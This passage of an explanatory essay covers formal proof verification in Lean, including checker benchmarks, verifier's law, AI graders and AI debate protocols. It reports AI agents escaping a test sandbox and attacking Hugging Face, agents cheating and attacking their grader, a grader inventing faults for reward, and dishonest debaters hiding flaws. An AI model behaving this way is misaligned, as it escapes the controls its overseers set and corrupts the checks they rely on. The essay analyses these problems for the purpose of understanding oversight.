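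The guarantee applies only when con-leche accepts a proof. *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (Lennon-Bertrand, 2025) distinguishes three properties of a perfect checker: whatever it accepts is correct, whatever it rejects is incorrect, and it always finishes. A checker that sometimes rejects a correct proof is a nuisance, but this flaw doesn't make it accept incorrect ones.

The proof about con-leche assumes that the set theory used for the model is free of contradictions. This theory is probably a little stronger than the usual one. Hales cites a 1997 paper in which Werner translated a close relative of Lean's logic into set theory. The translation needed extra axioms for "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sets so large that the usual axioms don't guarantee they exist. The proof also depends on the official Lean kernel, which checked it, though a doubter could run the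 proof through another checker.

The proof covers only con-leche's source code, so bugs in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make the program run incorrectly. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Rust has a different compiler and runtime, which are unlikely to contain the same bug, so checking a proof with both programs protects fairly well against such errors.

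Kurt Gödel showed that some assumption like the one about set theory has to remain. His second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency if it can express basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. Proving in Lean, with no added assumptions, that a kernel for the whole of Lean never accepts `False` would prove Lean's consistency within Lean, which is impossible if Lean is consistent. A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is consistent, but then somebody has to trust the stronger system.

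People can at least choose an assumption that is easy to examine. *A self-verifying theorem prover* (2009) starts with a checker that accepts only the most primitive steps and is simple enough for people to judge by reading it. A chain of proofs then leads to a much more capable checker at level 11.

### How much does a second checker add?

Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one in every 1,000 bad proofs, and a second checker has the same error rate but makes its mistakes independently. Out of a million bad proofs, the first accepts 1,000 and the second rejects all but one of those, so the combined error rate is one in a million.

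If the two checkers' errors are not independent, the second number in this product has to be the second checker's error rate on bad proofs that the first has already accepted. If that rate is one half, the pair accepts 500 of every million bad proofs, still half as many as the first checker would accept alone.

The two checkers' errors can't be treated as independent when someone is deliberately searching for a proof that fools both. That person needs to find only one such proof, which will then work every time. In the Collatz episode, one file got past both programs even though their bugs were unrelated. Even without such a search, a person who submits a million different bad proofs has a 63% chance of getting at least one through if the error rate is one in a million.

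A second checker still makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to exploit both programs at once, through either a bug they share or a separate bug in each. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and a single command rechecks a project with all of them.

The Lean Kernel Arena benchmark also gives some idea of how independent proof checkers are, since those it tests are written in many programming languages, including Haskell, COBOL and x86 assembly. Each checker receives 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases with no agreed answer, and can accept, reject or decline to judge each one. The benchmark ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject, and then by how quickly they check mathlib.

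Of the 36 checkers in the current round, 27 accept none of the invalid proofs, and the other nine each accept between one and six. The times below are estimates of total processor time, based on the number of instructions each program executes. A program that uses several processors at once can finish sooner.

| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs accepted | Time for mathlib |
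|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | Rust | 0 | 150 | 63 seconds |
| rpylean | Python | 4 | 148 | 96 seconds |
| con-ron | Rust | 0 | 144 | 9.6 minutes |
| nanoda | Rust | 0 | 148 | 16 minutes |
| con-leche | Lean | 0 | 144 | 17 minutes |
| official kernel | C++ | 0 | 150 | 33.7 minutes |
| lean4lean | Lean | 0 | 143 | 40.3 minutes |

Con-leche and con-ron accepted all but six of the valid proofs and declined those six. They also declined three of the invalid ones. Rpylean is among the fastest checkers but accepts four bad proofs, so speed is a poor guide to reliability. Even a perfect score shows only that a checker handles the kinds of mistake that somebody has thought to test.

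The checkers' errors overlap. The nine faulty checkers wrongly accept a proof 29 times in total. If these errors fell at random across the 97 invalid proofs, even four checkers would rarely accept the same proof, but six do. Judging by their names, the six include two pairs of closely related programs, which accounts for some of the overlap. Some proofs are probably also easy to get wrong. The number of independent checks is therefore well below 36, especially since the list counts two versions of the official kernel separately.

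Size could become a problem for all of them. De Moura mentions one formal project of over 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines. He says the current method of running outside checkers can't handle projects that large.

### Could a reviewer, a court or an AI model do the same job?

Academic journals have papers checked by peer reviewers, experts who advise the editor whether to accept them. In December 2026 Google DeepMind released a set of formalized research papers, including one by Noam Zeilberger. The formalization exposed a faulty but easily fixed step in the proof of a lemma. Zeilberger (2026) suspects that the reviewers read the passage a little too quickly because they believed the lemma, which was true. A kernel rejects a bad step even when the conclusion is true, as it did with the altered line 4 in the first section. Reviewers can't match this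 thoroughness just by trying harder, because people get tired and skim what they already believe.

Reviewers can do things no kernel does, such as judging whether a result is new or worth knowing. DeMillo and Lipton complain that a machine-checked proof conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified. This fairly describes the kernel's output, and it is a good reason to keep reviewers for the judgments a kernel can't make.

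A criminal court resembles a kernel in that an acquittal means the prosecution didn't prove its case, just as a rejected proof doesn't show that the theorem is false. Unlike a kernel, a court has no set of rules that anyone can apply without judgement. Jurors have to decide which witnesses to believe, but a kernel takes its premises as given. Laws use words such as "reasonable", which two careful judges may apply differently. The losing side can appeal, but the higher court's ruling stands because the court has authority, whereas someone who doubts a Lean proof can write a new checker without anyone's permission.

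An AI grader, a language model that judges answers from people or other models, is fast and can read arguments in ordinary language, but it lacks a kernel's simplicity. Even if it is accurate on average, nobody can work out from its billions of numerical settings which bad arguments it would accept. Writers can also learn which phrasing makes it more likely to accept an argument, while the wording around a formal proof makes no difference to a kernel. A second grader adds little protection if it is a copy of the first, and perhaps not much more if it is a different model trained on similar text, because the two will tend to accept the same bad arguments.

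## Is checking always easier than finding?

Writing a proof usually takes more effort than checking it with a kernel. This difference in effort between finding an answer and checking one is called verification asymmetry. In formal mathematics it is often enormous, so an AI system can make thousands of failed attempts on the way to a proof. But a kernel can only check a finished proof, and deciding that no proof exists is a much harder problem.

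### Checking a proof and searching for one

In a simple proof system like the one in the first section, the checker compares each line with at most two earlier ones. A proof is finite, so the check always ends. Even if the formulas are very long, the work grows no faster than roughly the square of the proof's length, so a proof ten times as long takes at most about a hundred times as much work.

Lean's checking time is less predictable, because a single step can require the kernel to do a long calculation. A short proof can therefore take hours to check, and the kernel might never finish checking some contrived ones. It accepts a proof only after it finishes, so a slow check delays the reader but doesn't mislead them.

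Searching for a proof has no such guarantee. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each showed that no program can determine, for every statement of basic logic, whether it has a proof. A program can still generate every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and check each one. If a proof exists, the program eventually reaches it. If none exists, the program runs forever, and someone watching can't tell whether there is no proof or the program hasn't reached it yet.

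The search does end if someone limits the length of the proof. Gödel asked about this case in a letter to John von Neumann in March 1956. He imagined a machine that takes a formula and a number n and decides whether the formula has a proof of n symbols. Such a machine could work by trying every string, but with an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 8 × 10¹⁶⁹ strings of length 100. Gödel wanted to know how much faster the best possible machine could be. If its running time grew only in proportion to n or n², he wrote, a machine could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. They would choose n so large that if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking more about the problem.

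Gödel's problem belongs to a class that computer scientists later named NP. In an NP problem, every "yes" answer has a certificate, extra output that lets a simple program confirm the answer without repeating the search. The program must finish in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. In Gödel's problem, the certificate is the proof itself, and the allowed proof length n counts as part of the problem's size.

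The P versus NP question is whether a program can also solve every such problem in polynomial time. Gödel's problem is one of the hardest in NP, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others. Most computer scientists expect that no such method exists. If they are right, no program can quickly find every short proof, but an AI system could still find many of the proofs that mathematicians want.

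### One witness or every case

In logic, a Σ₁ ("sigma-one") claim is that at least one object passes a check that always finishes, and a Π₁ ("pi-one") claim is that every object passes such a check. One object that passes, called a witness, proves a Σ₁ claim, and one counterexample refutes a Π₁ claim.

Fermat's Last Theorem is a Π₁ claim. A program can test any four numbers a, b, c and n, but no finite list of tests covers every case. The claim that the theorem has a proof in Lean is Σ₁, and Anthropic's 13 million lines are the witness.

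A long run of successful tests can be misleading. In 1769 Leonhard Euler made a conjecture which implies that four positive fifth powers never add up to another fifth power. Nobody found a counterexample until 1966, when Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to discover that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, which anyone with a calculator can confirm.

In *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, Kang and Kim (2026) use this distinction to compare two events of 2026. In July, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped an isolated test environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October, OpenAI released its catalogue of mathematical papers. Both times, an AI model proposed candidates and something more mechanical tested them. Lean's kernel checked the proofs, and the target computer tested the attacks, since an exploit either worked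 on it or didn't.

The mathematicians wanted to show that a proof exists, which is a Σ₁ claim, so finding one proof was enough. Security teams want to establish a Π₁ claim, that no exploit exists, while attackers have the easier task because they need only one exploit.

Kang and Kim prove that even an AI model trained on every known attack can't settle the harder claim, because its failure to break a program doesn't show that nobody can. Suppose a model proposes candidates, a checker tests them, and another program works out in advance how many candidates to try before giving up. A reported success is always right, because the checker has confirmed it. Now suppose the system wrongly reports failure on only a finite number of problems. Somebody could put those problems and their answers in a table for the system to consult first, and it would then answer every problem correctly. Church and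 Turing showed that no system can do this for proofs, and Kang and Kim show the same for exploits. The system must therefore miss answers to infinitely many problems. This is true however good the model is, although a better model will find more of the answers.

There is an exception when the search has a known limit. To find out whether 97 has a divisor other than 1 and itself, you only need to try the numbers from 2 to 9, because any larger divisor would be paired with one in that range. In principle, someone could also check every state that a real computer can reach, because its memory is finite. But a machine with n bits of memory can have 2ⁿ states, and n is in the billions, so checking them all is impractical.

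A Π₁ claim therefore usually needs a proof that covers all cases at once. Take a program that starts a counter at 0 and adds 2 at every step. No number of test runs can show that the counter will never reach 7. But the counter starts even and adding 2 keeps it even, so it can never reach 7, which is odd. Programmers call a property like being even here an invariant, and they use far more complicated invariants to prove claims about real software.

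Sometimes the proof is very short. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, mentions certificates of infeasibility, which show that an optimization problem has no solution. For example, no numbers satisfy x ≥ 3, y ≥ 1 and x + 2y ≤ 4, because the first two conditions make x + 2y at least 5. The post also gives the example of prime numbers. Proving that a large number is prime can take a lot of computation, but the computer can produce a certificate that others can check quickly.

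Kang and Kim treat a claim without a proof as having no assurance at all. This standard works well for theorems but is too strict for most decisions about security. If a strong team attacks a program for a month and fails, the program is probably safer than one that nobody has attacked. Their result also doesn't show how often a search misses an answer in practice. Still, the July attack shows that finding no flaws can be weak evidence of safety. OpenAI had tested the environment, but the agents escaped through a component for fetching software packages by combining several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

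### What the Fermat proof cost

Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem gives measurements for both finding and checking a very large proof. Dozens of Claude agents worked on it from August 7 to 17. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, they produced about six billion output tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model writes one at a time. They ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, which has a list price of $50 per million output tokens (Willison, *GPT‑6 Astra*, 2026). At that price, the output would cost about $300,000. This estimate leaves out the text the agents read, the staff's time and apparently several earlier attempts, in which the agents lost track of the project. Buzzard has £1 million over five years for his own formalization of the theorem, and in Xena's *FLT* (2026) he wondered whether Anthropic had spent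 more.

Checking the result took much less time and money, but it still required a powerful machine. Buzzard's own computer quickly ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Compiling the proof took nearly 20 times as long as compiling mathlib. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports a full build time of 5 hours and 52 minutes on a similar machine, about one forty-fifth of the time the agents had needed. Even if such a machine cost $10 an hour to rent, a build would cost about $60, or one five-thousandth of the estimated cost of the output tokens.

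The check could have taken even less work. The work required depends on the proof as written, which may be much longer than necessary. When Anthropic asked Claude to assess the finished project, Claude reported that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files were exact copies of material elsewhere in the project. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. An author who can have a machine check everything has less reason to be brief, and the extra length makes more work for everyone who repeats the check.

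Checking informal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem took a lot of expert time. A prize of 100,000 gold marks, announced in 1908, attracted 621 incorrect proofs in its first year, and somebody had to find a mistake in each. Andrew Wiles presented what he believed was a proof in June 1993. Several mathematicians examined it intensively for two months before one of them asked a question that exposed a serious gap. Wiles took about a year to repair it, with help from Richard Taylor.

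### Verifier's law

If a computer can check answers easily, developers can use the results to train an AI model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He calls this "verifier's law" and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

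Wei gives examples where checking is easier than finding, about as hard, and harder. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking the sum, because the obvious way to check it is to do the addition again. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

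Preparation can make checking easier. A teacher with an answer key can mark a mathematics competition quickly, and a good set of test cases makes a program easier to judge. Somebody has to write the key or the tests in advance, but they then help with checking every later answer.

Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on. The table applies them to a formal proof and to the diet.

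| Condition | Formal proof | New diet |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good answer is | Yes, once the formal statement is fixed | Partly, since people may value weight, long life and enjoyment differently |
| A check takes seconds | Usually, but nearly six hours for the Fermat proof | No, it takes years |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Only with many volunteers |
| The result closely tracks quality | Yes, apart from soundness bugs | No, people differ and don't always keep to the diet |
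| Answers are easy to rank from better to worse | No, the kernel only accepts or rejects | Yes, on a measure such as blood pressure |

A formal proof fails at least one of the five conditions, as the last row shows. Wei addresses this by averaging the yes-or-no results over many problems, which gives a model's overall success rate.

There are good reasons to doubt that this is a law. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and asks for the factors, a computer can check an answer in a split second, but finding one is practically impossible. A wrong guess gives almost no clue about where to look next, so repeated attempts teach a model very little. Wei's prediction avoids this counterexample by covering only solvable tasks. But that makes it hard to refute unless we can tell in advance which tasks are solvable, because any task that models fail at can be called unsolvable.

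Wei also points out, as evidence, that AI has solved most of the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers have proposed. But Wei adds that a benchmark is unlikely to become popular unless it meets the first four conditions. Researchers therefore have much better records of progress on tasks that are easy to check than on tasks that aren't. AI may well have improved more slowly on tasks that are hard to check, but a list of popular benchmarks can't show whether it has.

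Wei also gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build but which any layperson can check quickly. A layperson can see whether photos upload and messages arrive. But the site's security is not easy to verify, because "no stranger can read other people's private messages" is a Π₁ claim.

The most serious objection is that training against a weak checker teaches a model to produce whatever the checker accepts. Suppose a model writes 10,000 attempts at a hard proof and 10 are correct. An AI grader accepts all 10, along with 1% of the wrong ones, which is about 100. Only one accepted attempt in eleven is correct, even though the grader judges 99% of attempts correctly. If training rewards all 110 equally, most of the reward goes to wrong proofs that the grader accepts, and the model will probably write more of them.

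This is compatible with Wei's law, since such a grader doesn't meet the fourth condition, but it limits what can be concluded from a high score. OpenAI's July agents did behave this way, though during a test, and the incident doesn't show why. Their task was to break into a system and retrieve a piece of text as evidence. According to Kang and Kim, most had already obtained the text by cheating, and they attacked the grader before anything else.

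### Judging work without a formal checker

AI companies also train and use models to grade proofs in ordinary language. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), rewarding a grader for matching human experts' scores. The grader could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right low score while inventing the faults it described, so DeepSeek added a second model to check whether the faults were real. This addresses one weakness, but the second model is also a language model and can make mistakes too.

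In the Fermat project, before anyone tried to prove an intermediate statement, other Claude agents usually checked informally whether it was true. They caught several false statements early, but on the last day reviewing agents passed two false lemmas. Another agent found a counterexample to one by calculating a case that the reviewer had only argued about. For the other, the reviewer had cancelled a term on the wrong side of an equation. Anthropic doesn't report how often such mistakes happened. They couldn't have made the final theorem false, because a sound kernel never accepts a proof of a false lemma, but they could have wasted a lot of work.

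Research proposals have no equivalent of a proof checker's kernel to catch errors that reviewers miss. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *SoundnessBench*, a collection of 1,099 real machine learning proposals, and asked 12 leading models whether the methods were sound. The models persistently overestimated how sound the methods were. The answers counted as correct came from human reviewers' opinions, which are only a proxy for actual soundness.

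*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. At first the researchers agreed with one another on 53% of comparisons, barely better than chance. Discussing the proposals in pairs and keeping only the judgements researchers felt strongly confident about raised this to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with that researcher on 77% of these pairs.

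The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60%. The other 18 scored within the range that guessing could easily produce. Even the 60% may be partly luck. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, there would be around a 40% chance that at least one did this well. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and by as much when it scored one proposal at a time, so it probably has some real ability.

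Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with the quality of the research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to.

Several of the models that scored no better than guessing, including Claude Opus 5, were newer than Fable 5. The test therefore provides no evidence that rapid progress in mathematics has carried over to this kind of judgement.

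A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models couldn't search the web. More time might well help both, but the test would still measure agreement with experts. To learn which of two proposals was better, somebody would have to carry out both projects, which could take months.

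## Can work be checked one step at a time?

A proof checker can check an argument one line at a time, because whether a step is valid depends only on the step and the statements it cites. This property is called local checkability. In the five-line derivation from the first section, the checker can approve line 5 without knowing how anyone arrived at line 4. Someone reviewing a research proposal, by contrast, has to judge the plan as a whole.

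Checking work one step at a time allows people to use a lemma, a smaller theorem used to prove a larger one, without reading its proof. Suppose a long proof uses Lemma 12 in forty places. If someone finds a shorter proof of Lemma 12, all forty uses remain valid, because they rely only on what the lemma states. If the lemma's proof turns out to be wrong, the rest of the long proof still shows that the theorem follows from Lemma 12, and somebody can try to prove the lemma another way.

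### The blueprint method

Local checkability also lets many people work on one proof at once. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, describe a method now standard among Lean users. The organizers write a blueprint, a readable outline that breaks the theorem into small lemmas and notes which depend on which. Software by Patrick Massot and others turns the outline into a graph, coloured to show progress on each piece. The organizers state the lemmas in Lean and put `sorry` where the proofs should go. Anyone can then claim a lemma on a public forum and submit a proof, which a server checks automatically.

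Reservoir, Lean's package index, has an example about natural numbers. The goal is a + b = b + a, and the blueprint derives it from two lemmas, 0 + a = a and (a + 1) + b = (a + b) + 1. One person can prove the goal from the lemmas while both lemmas still contain `sorry`. Lean tracks which theorems depend on a `sorry`, so people can tell the unfinished result from a complete one. Once other people prove the lemmas, the goal is proved too, with no further work from its author.

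The organizers don't need to know or trust the contributors, but they do need to agree on the main definitions early, because everyone's work depends on them. Bolan and colleagues also advise splitting proofs into many small lemmas and spelling out details that mathematicians would normally call obvious. These details can take more effort than the clever parts. In an earlier project on the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, the last fact left to prove was that no two of the sets {1}, {2} and {3, 4} overlap.

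AI systems can use the same method. *Goedel-Architect* describes a system that writes a blueprint, tries to prove its lemmas in parallel, and revises the blueprint when some of the proofs fail.

### 22 million questions about algebra

Most blueprint projects formalize a known proof. In September 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project to find out whether a large group could do new mathematics this way.

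The project studied magmas. A magma is a set with an operation, written ⋄, that combines any two members into a member of the set. A law is an equation that must hold for all members, such as the commutative law, x ⋄ y = y ⋄ x. Leaving out trivial variants, 4,694 laws use the operation at most four times. For every ordered pair of different laws, the project set out to determine whether every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

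Many of them are easy. The law x = x ⋄ y implies x = x ⋄ (y ⋄ x), because the first law holds whatever you put in place of y. The associative law, x ⋄ (y ⋄ z) = (x ⋄ y) ⋄ z, doesn't imply the commutative law, because the operation that always returns its left-hand input is associative but not commutative.

The work went faster than its organizer expected. After 48 hours, Tao (2024) wrote in *Thoughts and impressions thread* that a large fraction of the questions would probably soon have answers. That same day another participant, Nicholas Carlini, posted 54,000 proofs that a program had generated. By the fifth day only about 3 million questions remained. The hardest took months, and the project answered the last one on April 14, 2025. About 37% of the implications are true.

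More than fifty people contributed, along with several kinds of software. The table summarizes the account by Bolan and colleagues.

| Who or what | Contribution |
|---|---|
| People working by hand | Ideas for new kinds of counterexample, including about two dozen very delicate ones. The hardest needed over 4,000 lines of Lean. |
| Exhaustive search | 524 magmas with at most four members, which together refute more than 13 million implications |
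| Automated theorem provers, such as Vampire and Prover9 | Proofs of enough true implications to derive all the others |
| Simple rules, such as "if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C" | A reduction from about 8.2 million true implications to 10,657 that needed their own proof |
| Large language models | Code for the websites, some autocompletion in Lean, and one guess that settled every implication from a particular law |

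Automated theorem provers are programs that search for proofs in simple logical languages. These programs can have bugs, so the project's participants wrote scripts that translated each prover's output into a Lean proof for the kernel to check.

One of these proofs shows that law 999 implies law 86. With the letters renamed, law 999 is a ⋄ ((b ⋄ c) ⋄ (a ⋄ d)) = d, and law 86 is a ⋄ (b ⋄ (a ⋄ d)) = d. Vampire assumed that law 999 holds but that law 86 fails for some members. By law 999, every member d is the result of combining two members, so b ⋄ c can stand for any member. Replacing it with a single letter gives law 86. Together with the assumption that law 86 fails, this produces a member that is different from itself, which is a contradiction. The script turned each of these steps into a line of Lean. If Vampire had made a mistake in one step, the translated proof would have failed at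 the line for that step.

### What went wrong, and what people had to judge

Several problems arose outside Lean. If a variable has no explicit "for all", Prover9 puts one in front of the whole formula. Some participants forgot this and entered a different question from the one they meant. They got false proofs of an implication about finite magmas, the only one (apart from its mirror image) that the project never settled. It was still open in March 2026, according to *Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws* (2026). Early on, renumbering eleven laws led to many typing errors. On the seventh day, the participants mistakenly thought for a while that they had proved or conjectured 99.958% of the answers.

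Lean didn't check how the full list of answers was put together either. The participants formalized 10,657 true implications and 586,925 false ones, and ordinary programs derived the other 21.4 million answers from these. The rules are simple and an error seems unlikely, but anyone who relies on the full list has to trust those programs as well. Bolan and colleagues say a single Lean theorem covering all the answers would be possible in principle.

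People had to decide which questions were worth asking, how to define a magma in Lean and how to divide up the work. They also reviewed the formal statements, since Lean would have accepted a correct proof about the wrong law. They made some poor decisions, such as building a theory of "free magmas" before noticing that mathlib already had one. By then it was too much trouble to switch.

Bolan and colleagues also trained a small neural network to predict the answers. It was right 99.7% of the time, which leaves about 66,000 wrong answers, and a user can't tell which. Tao and Damek Davis have since launched a competition based on the project, the *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*. *A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication* (2026) explains that in the second stage, an answer of "true" must come with a Lean proof and an answer of "false" with a magma that breaks the implication,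 so a correct answer with only a sketch of a proof gets no credit.

### Finding an error by reading a few random bits

Lean's kernel checks every step of a proof. A reader who only samples an ordinary proof will probably miss an isolated mistake. If a million-line proof has one wrong line, a random sample of 1,000 lines has a one in 1,000 chance of including it.

In 1992 a group of computer scientists proved the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proofs") theorem, which shows that a formal proof can be rewritten so that a checker needs to read only a small sample of it. For Gödel's question from the previous section, whether a formula has a proof of at most n symbols, the theorem provides a mechanical way to turn such a proof into a longer text. A checker reads a few bits of this text, chosen at random, and the number of bits doesn't grow with the length of the proof. If the original proof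 is correct, the checker always accepts. If the formula has no proof of that length, the checker rejects any text at least half the time, so the chance that a text passes twenty independent checks is less than one in a million.

This works because the rewriting spreads any error over much of the text. The original method uses polynomials, expressions such as 3x² + 5x + 1. Two different polynomials whose highest power is at most 100 can be equal for at most 100 inputs. If you compare them at a random whole number from 1 to 10,000, you have at least a 99% chance of seeing a difference, even if only one coefficient differs. Roughly, the new text lists values of polynomials that encode the proof, plus extra values used to check that the listed values come from polynomials.

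The author has to finalize the text before the checker chooses where to look, and the checker still has to read the formula itself. Lean users have little need for the method because the kernel can usually check the whole proof in a reasonable time. The method doesn't work on arguments in prose, because the rewriting relies on exact rules for what counts as a valid step.

### Numbered steps for human readers

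The computer scientist Leslie Lamport has tried to make proofs for human readers easier to check step by step. In *How to Write a Proof*, he recalls writing proofs in the usual way, as a series of lemmas mixing prose and formulas. When the proofs were complicated, he got lost in the details and couldn't keep track of what he had already proved.

His solution was to arrange the steps in a hierarchy. For example, to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even, a writer starts with step 1, writing the numbers as 2j + 1 and 2k + 1 and citing the definition of "odd". In step 2, she writes their sum as 2(j + k + 1), citing step 1. In step 3, she concludes that the sum is even, citing step 2 and the definition of "even". A reader who doubts step 2 can check steps 2.1 and 2.2 beneath it, which give the algebra in more detail, while other readers skip them.

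Lamport (2011), in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, says that this method "makes it harder to prove things that are not true". That seems plausible, since an author who must name the reason for each step will notice when there isn't one. But his evidence is mainly his own experience over twenty years, and few mathematicians have adopted the method. In a note on the paper, he says that the audience for a talk on the subject listened calmly but was still not ready to try it. A person must also still judge whether each of the smallest steps is right.

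### Debates that search for the faulty step

An argument may have too many steps for a person to check. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer and direct a human judge to the point where they disagree. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system submits a large change to a program, and the other claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first system goes through the function line by line. The second disputes one line, which uses outside code, and says the program uses a different version of that code from the one in the documentation. The judge only has to check which version the program uses.

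This works only if the honest debater can find the faulty step. In 2020 Beth Barnes described what are now called obfuscated arguments, in which nobody can find it. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that x is prime, when it is really the product of two 300-digit primes that neither debater knows. The dishonest debater divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a divisor of x. A fast test shows that x is not prime, so the opponent knows that at least one of the ten claims is false. But finding a false claim and narrowing its range down to a divisor would amount to factoring x, which is practically impossible. If the opponent picks a range without a divisor, everything the dishonest debater then says about it is true.

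A judge could run the test in this case, but most questions have no such test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments also came up in experiments. A formal proof doesn't have this weakness, because the kernel would require a proof for all ten ranges, while the judge of a debate follows only one branch.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules to deal with this. The prover, Alice, still divides her claim into smaller ones, but the estimator, Bob, now gives a probability for each instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. If she is right about the direction, she earns more the further off he was. A human judgement settles the last round. In the example with ten ranges, Bob can say that each claim has a 10% chance of being false. Alice doesn't know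 where the flaw is, so she will probably pick a true claim, for which Bob is only 10 percentage points off. If she does the same in the next round, he is off by about one point, so she gains very little by hiding the flaw.

The proof that honesty wins holds only if an honest Alice can answer every smaller claim that her argument uses. The guarantee for Bob holds on average over many questions, so he may lose on a particular one. His work also grows about eightfold with each extra claim per round.

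The argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts can't create a large doubt about the whole. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. For example, suppose two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. Here ρ is 4, so if each study has at most a 2% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most an 8% chance. But if a conclusion needs all of 100 claims to be true, ρ is 100, and the same 2% gives a limit of 200%, which guarantees nothing. Long mathematical proofs have this problem because one bad step can ruin them. Bob can defeat unstable arguments even when they are correct, so this kind of debate suits conclusions with more evidence than they need much better than long chains of reasoning.

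Stability was difficult to define. An earlier preprint used the wrong kind of probability in the definition, which made its main theorem incorrect. Three of the authors later found and fixed the error.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) sets out a simpler set of rules. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose one of her claims to examine. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support her conclusion, when in fact most don't. She must then be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counts as support. If Bob checks one of those at random, he has at least a 25% chance of finding a false claim, and with ten independent picks the chance is about 94%. But if she says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a single mistake could reverse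 the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The new rules don't let her rely on such a narrow majority.

Random checks work here, much as they do in the PCP theorem, because an error can't be confined to one place. In the PCP theorem, rewriting the proof ensures this, while Li and colleagues exclude arguments in which one small error could decide the outcome. They prove that honesty is then the best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. They also prove that no other rules can do much better if the debaters can only ask for human judgements and know nothing about how people reach them.

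These theorems assume that the human judgement at the end is right. Two experiments from October 2026 give reasons for doubt, and the papers' titles state their main results. In one version of the experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), two AI debaters argued for opposite statements over three rounds and weren't allowed to concede, and a judge then picked a winner. The paper's result is encouraging for human judges, but it suggests that a weaker AI model may be a poor substitute for one. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), the debaters' instructions fixed the evidence and the conclusion and varied only the style in which the debaters connected the two. In the version with three rounds, the judge weighed two whole cases, which is harder than looking up a version number, so neither result is strong evidence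 against debates that narrow down to a single step.

### Why the steps of empirical work are harder to separate

A proved lemma adds no doubt to a later proof, however often people cite it. A measurement has a margin of error, and some of that error carries into every calculation that uses it. If a researcher multiplies five estimates that are each 5% too high, the result is about 28% too high, even though a reviewer might accept each estimate on its own.

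Empirical steps can also go wrong together. Suppose nine studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and a reader goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 1,100 cases. If all nine use the same survey and the only risk is that the survey is faulty, the majority is wrong one time in ten. A reviewer who checks the studies separately may never notice that they share a source. The stability condition's limit applies however the errors are linked, but somebody still has to estimate how likely each study is to be wrong.

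Work can be flawed even when every step is correct. Li and colleagues mention a researcher who calculates statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then analyses the most surprising one. With 100 subgroups and the usual 5% threshold, about five would show an effect by chance alone. A reader of the resulting paper would need to know about the other 99 subgroups to see the problem.

New information can also weaken a step that used to be reasonable. A wet street is good evidence of rain until you learn that a street-cleaning truck has just gone past. This can't happen to a formal proof, because adding premises never makes a valid derivation invalid.

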